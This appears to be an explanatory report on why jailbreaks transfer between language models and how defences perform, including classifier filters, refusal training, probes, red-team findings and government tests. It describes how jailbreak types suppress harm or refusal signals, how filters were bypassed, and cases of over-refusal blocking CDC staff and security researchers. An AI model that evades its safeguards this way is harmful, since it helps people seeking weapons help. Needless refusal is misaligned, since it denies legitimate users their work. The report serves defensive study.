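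A harm detector trained on Llama and transferred by a rotation to Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention mechanism, separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.33 when the researchers fitted the rotation to mismatched requests. On an especially hard category of requests that they had left out, the transferred detector scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own detector scored 0.78. In all six combinations in the main comparison, removing a refusal direction transferred from another model weakened refusals about as much as removing the model's own refusal direction. The effect was weaker in a third type of model, RWKV-6.

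These results make it less likely that shared refusal mechanisms depend on common ancestry or on one type of architecture. Shared training data could still explain them, since models from different developers learn from much of the same public text. The results also come from changing models' internals, and Bosco and Srinivasan did not test whether the models with the best-matched directions were vulnerable to the same reworded requests.

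Models seem to recognise harm and refuse requests through partly separate processes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested this by following harmless requests with a question about whether they could cause harm. Pushing the model's representations along a "harmfulness" direction changed its answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction usually left the answer at no, although it made the model refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. The refusal direction was also more consistent across kinds of harm than the harmfulness direction. In reply to a reader, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may do little more than trigger the usual words of a refusal.

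Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same distinction to compare successful jailbreaks of three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured both signals just before the model began its reply:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting in ordinary language | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

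Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns, and the same arrangement of directions appeared in five model families. This suggests attacks can transfer for different reasons. A persona may work on two models because both detect signs of harm but fail to refuse, while disguised code may work because neither detects the harm in time.

The middle row is a problem for any simple account of refusal, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. The results also depend on the layer. The researchers took these measurements near the end of the model, where the two directions are most distinct, but in the middle layers the directions almost merge. For the persona and rewriting attacks, both signals became strong after the model had already started to answer.

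Other studies found further similarities between attacks. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery derived a correction from one class of jailbreak and found that it also weakened very different classes. They suggest that the attacks may exploit a common mechanism. That is possible, but a correction that makes a model more likely to refuse could work against many attacks even if their mechanisms differ.

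The link to refusal is more direct for machine-optimised strings. Ball and colleagues found that strings were more likely to transfer if they pushed the model's representation further away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between two requests had little to do with whether a string that worked on one would work on the other. These findings are correlations, though Ball and colleagues also used them to make attacks stronger. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that reworded requests may behave differently from these strings.

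Some of what models share may have little to do with safety. Models also refuse questions when they don't know the answer, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that these knowledge refusals share a substantial direction with safety refusals. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Joad and colleagues similarly found that many kinds of refusal use a common core of internal features, along with features specific to a subject or style. An attack that disrupts this core could work on many subjects, and on any other model with a similar core.

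This research began with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), but the claim in its title now looks too simple. Its analysis of machine-optimised strings also covered only one string on one small Qwen model. The researchers generated 100 strings and found one that worked well on a wide range of requests. They limited the analysis to that string and model because they had trouble finding strings that worked across both requests and models.

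### What this means for closed models

None of these studies shows why attacks transfer between the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Measuring the overlap of neighbours or finding a refusal direction requires access to a model's internal activations, which the companies don't release for those models. The largest model in the study by Angell and colleagues has 70 billion parameters, and most of the interpretability work used models with fewer than ten billion.

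Many of these measurements also describe a model just before it starts to reply, but leading models reason before they answer. A model may start with a weak refusal signal and still recognise the harm while reasoning. In a commercial product, an attack can also fail because a filter blocked it, and that failure is not evidence of how the model represents the request.

Success rates alone are weak evidence of what two closed models have in common. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that OpenAI probably used the same safety methods for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because past-tense requests succeeded about equally often on both. That is a reasonable guess for two models from one company, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemma 2 9B also had identical success rates, and this does not show that OpenAI and Google used the same methods. Comparing which requests succeeded on each model would tell us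 more.

Developers could test these explanations more directly than outsiders can. A company could give two copies of one pretrained model different safety training, then try the same attacks on both. Shared pretraining would be the likelier explanation if the copies failed on mostly the same attacks, and gaps in safety training would be likelier if they failed on different ones. No company seems to have published such a test on a leading model.

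## Which defences have worked, and what do they cost?

Safety filters trained to catch jailbreaks have the best measured results of any defence, but the strongest ones cover only a few subjects, chiefly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Other defences change the model itself, by training it to refuse more wordings of a harmful request, reason about its rules or give safer answers, or by removing some of what it has learned. Developers can make almost any of these defences stricter if they accept more refusals of harmless requests, so a low attack success rate means little unless those refusals are also reported.

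### Training on more refusals

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests in the past tense removed its weakness to past-tense rephrasing but also made it refuse harmless questions. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute such refusals to training that pairs the whole of a harmful request with a refusal, even though most of its words are harmless. A model trained to refuse a request for help with a fraudulent video, for example, also learns to refuse ordinary phrases in it, such as "can you help me" and "create a video".

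To test this, the researchers removed the harmful part from their training requests. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused under 4% of the harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%, though only 45% after the researchers loosely reworded the remainders. The further a request's wording is from the training examples, the less likely the model is to refuse it, whether the request is harmless, as here, or harmful, as in a rephrasing attack.

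Xue and colleagues then used the remainders as training examples with helpful answers, in place of a general collection of harmless requests. These are the results for the same model:

| Training | Harmful requests answered (mean of three sets) | Harmless maths questions refused | Harmless requests on risky subjects refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 0% | 10% |
| Refusals and about 22,000 general examples | 0.5% | 95.75% | 96% |
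| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 4.4% | 0.99% | 56% |

The matched examples are clearly better, because a model that refuses nearly every school maths problem is useless. But with them the model answered more harmful requests and still refused over half of the harmless requests on risky subjects. The paper states that its method brings refusals below their starting level, but for this model refusals ended above that level on all five harmless sets. The exact rates are doubtful because responses were judged using a list of refusal phrases, but that hardly casts doubt on a difference as large as the one for maths.

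### Teaching the reasons for refusing

The form of the refusal also matters. In a typical training example, the reply opens with a stock apology and then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained small open models on the whole reply, the apology alone or the explanation alone. They then asked the models harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to "shoot" a good photo.

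When trained on whole replies, including the apology, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of one set of these questions. When trained on only the explanation, it answered 71%, and when the explanation named the specific act that was wrong, 80%. Removing the apology barely changed safety. With or without it, the model complied with 2% of the requests in AdvBench and about a fifth of those in four tougher, jailbreak-style tests, though compliance rose from 2% to 6% on one other set of harmful requests. Kim and Kim conclude that the repeated apology encourages a model to react to surface features of the request.

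Developers of reasoning models train them to work through their safety rules before answering. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. A model writes practice answers with the rules in its prompt, and another model selects the answers that follow them. Training on those answers teaches the first model to recall the rules without being shown them. In principle, this works well against reworded requests because the model can restate what the user wants and compare that with a rule, however unusual the original wording.

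The public evidence that reasoning helps models resist these attacks is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the 2025 joint exercise, but the models also differed in other ways, and some reasoning models have answered requests that they had already classified as harmful.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can, instead of requiring it to either answer or refuse each request. For example, the model can explain in general terms how locks fail and leave out the details that would help a burglar. This should make the user's wording matter less, because a dangerous detail is just as dangerous when the request for it is written as a poem.

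*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models give helpful replies without giving unsafe ones. It used 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Each reply got a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and an unsafe reply scored 0 however helpful it was. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the mean for all models was 0.42. A perfect average isn't realistic, because a good reply to a malicious prompt often can't help much.

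The researchers also counted how often a model was safe on all three versions of a task. Suppose one model fails on one version of every task, and another fails on all three versions of a third of the tasks. Both have an average safety of 67%, but the first is never safe on all three versions of a task, while the second is for 67% of tasks. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was more consistent across the versions of each task.

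Changing only the wording of an ambiguous prompt often switched a model's reply between safe and unsafe. General answers were not reliably safe, since even without instructions they could reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task, and then helped with that task in detail, were unsafe much less often. Across the three versions, replies were also less safe when the request was for explanations or troubleshooting than when it was for plans or procedures, perhaps because models are more sensitive to requests for steps.

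GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them and graded the replies. These two models also had the best and joint second-best average scores, so the ranking may be biased in their favour. The grader is a less likely cause of the instability under paraphrase, although inconsistent grading would produce some of it.

### Filters that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the filters with the most detailed public record. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic uses language models to generate many artificial examples from the rules, then trains the filters on them. When the rules change, it can generate new examples and retrain. In that paper,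 one filter checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it.

The first prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic reports that an updated version reduced the jailbreak success rate to 4.4%, from 86% without the classifiers. It used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

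Testers later found two kinds of attack that got past separate filters for requests and replies. One breaks harmful content into pieces that look innocent, and the other gets the model to disguise its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's three-step response. Anthropic first replaced the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the request. It then put a filter that needs less computation in front, so that the more demanding one had to read only suspicious exchanges. Finally, it replaced the front filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chat model has already computed.

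For each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of the model's internal values at that point, w gives each value a weight, b is a constant and σ converts the result to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The system follows a running average, so one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a second filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score, before conversion to a probability, is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the second filter's. The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

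A probe takes very little computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a flaw is serious if a single strategy got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

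| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a large model, which removes one of the main reasons companies have for not using such filters.

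The gain in robustness is less certain than the falling rate of flaws makes it look. If the final system were as weak as the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed partway through. Nobody in the paid programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions for either of the last two systems, but outside experts found some for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

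Filters can also make successful attacks less useful by forcing attackers to disguise their requests more heavily. Of two attacks that got past the old filters, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose much less accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues don't give separate figures for plain rewording, so it is unclear how far the results apply to it. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. But in the small Llama model that Chua and colleagues studied, rewording suppressed the signal of harm until the reply had begun. This is a good reason to keep the probe running throughout the reply, as Anthropic does.

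A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a harmful request needs no rewording when the filter is off. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in a risk report.

### Using transfer for defence

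A filter that reads only the prompt has to predict how the model will respond. Used this way, the open filter LlamaGuard 2 caught just 71.6% of one type of automatically generated attack on Llama 3 70B. A filter that also reads the reply usually works better, but it can't decide until the large model has finished writing.

Cai and colleagues propose first showing the prompt to much smaller "draft" models, which have between 125 million and 1 billion parameters and can therefore write several replies quickly. An existing filter reads the drafts together with the prompt, and the large model sees the prompt only if the filter passes it. The method relies on transfer, because an attack that gets a harmful reply from the large model will often get one from a small model too, and the filter can detect the attack from that reply. In the agent competitions, too, attacks on resistant models usually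 worked on weaker ones.

Compared with a filter that read only the prompt, the method let through 32.4% fewer attacks on average. It passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the ordinary filter. It was also 97% faster than a filter that waited for Llama 3 70B to reply.

Results varied widely around this average, with a standard deviation of 32.9%. The average also covers only two automated search methods. The researchers generated attacks with a third, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language, but they left it out of the average even though it is the closest to a rephrasing attack. Ciphers would probably also be a problem, because a very small model can't decode them and would write harmless nonsense where the large model would answer. For now the defence is a promising addition to other filters on open models, but nobody seems to have tested it on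 a leading commercial model.

### Removing dangerous material from training

All of these defences are meant to stop a model from revealing dangerous information it has learned. A developer can instead leave some of that material out of the training data. Rewording a request can't extract information the model never learned, and the protection remains when people download the model and run it without filters.

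Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from October 2026. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so most of the increase between the two models remained.

Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to remove because it draws on programming and an understanding of how computers work, which developers want the model to have, and a capable model can work out much of the rest. Removal could work better for subjects that depend on rare facts. Removal also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including security staff who need to understand attacks, whereas a company can switch off a filter for customers it trusts.

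### How deployed products held up

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking for information that would help someone plan a violent or destructive attack. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that November, the prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got past them all with common techniques and obtained a workable plan from each platform in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

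This is stronger evidence about finished products than most academic tests, because the investigators tested the whole system. It also addresses the usual doubt about whether the answers were any good. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but is concerned that the platforms assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months.

We can't tell from the test how often such attempts succeed. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran it once on each platform and randomly assigned each one to one of two scenarios. GAO doesn't reveal which platform gave which result, so we can't rank the companies either. GAO also withheld details to prevent misuse, and "common techniques" might include role-play or gradual persuasion as well as rewording.

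Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually and use several layers of protection. All four have changed their models and safeguards since the test. Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, accepted that the companies were working on the problem but still called misuse a growing risk to the country. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the changes helped unless the test is repeated.

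The scenarios didn't involve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's figures for its classifiers on those subjects. But filters don't make those subjects safe either. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that in July 2026, researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The highest success rate was 88%. The researchers used multi-turn attacks rather than single reworded requests.

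### How much effort does a bypass take?

For a system that someone will eventually break, the time it takes is a better measure than whether it breaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs experts who look for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get harmful and accurate help with a long task. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from after GPT-5's release in August 2025, gives some of its times:

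- For two models released six months apart, the time to break the safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to over seven hours.
- On a single model, biological misuse took about five hours and other kinds of harm about 10 minutes.
- The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours.

The team had broken every model it tried. In the 10-minute case, it used a public attack it already knew, so the time increased partly because the team no longer had a ready-made method. Davies calls time a rough measure, and an amateur would presumably take much longer than the institute's staff.

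In data from a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. Davies credits most of the improvement to deliberate spending on filters and training, which explains why one model can be 30 times harder to break on biology than on another subject. A quick jailbreak posted online and a company's report of hundreds of hours without one may therefore both be accurate accounts of the same model.

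That spending includes repeated testing. Between May and August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI says the teams spoke about once a week.

Automated attacks may soon make the time a human expert needs to break a safeguard a poor guide to its strength. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated tester Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people had in 23 of 24 biosecurity test set-ups and tied in the other, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). A developer can use such a tool to find flaws before release. If attackers build something similar, though, they may need only an afternoon of computing to break a safeguard that would take a human expert weeks.

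### Who pays for over-refusal?

Anthropic's newest filters have a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the requests it flagged must have been harmful, so the share of harmless requests refused should be below 0.05%.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the earlier type for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and measured against that system the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. These differences partly reflect where Anthropic set each filter's threshold.

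A low average refusal rate can also mean frequent refusals for a few people. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns the biology that a filter guards, and the filter refuses only those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that it refused half of them. Most users would never notice, but a virologist would be refused often. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did.

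Claude seems to have blocked staff of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, according to Constantin, who draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. People studying an outbreak need to ask how a virus spreads and infects, and a safety filter can't easily distinguish them from people who intend harm. This single reported case doesn't show how common such failures are, but the block came when delay could matter.

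Safety filters also cause problems for security researchers. The safeguards of leading American models hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while it was analysing an attack in July 2026. It used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). An attacker can download the same model, so in cases like this, strict filters on the best products hinder the defender more than the attacker.

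Special access for vetted organisations, such as Anthropic offers with Claude Mythos, should reduce this drawback. It works better for institutions that apply in advance than for a small laboratory or a company in the middle of an emergency.

### Delaying a release

A developer can hold back a model if its filters are too weak, or if strengthening them would block too many harmless requests. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the stated aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

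In an essay from the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive writes that the danger of misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them" (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but thinks companies need to slow down enough to get the safeguards right. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for the sake of security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

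The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't think its present filters are good enough for more capable models, despite their test results. That would be reasonable, because the same jailbreak does more damage when the model behind the filter is more capable. Anvil's results appeared 17 days before the pause and may have contributed to it, though this is a guess. Customers have to wait for a better model, and Anthropic loses business if they go to a competitor that has not paused.
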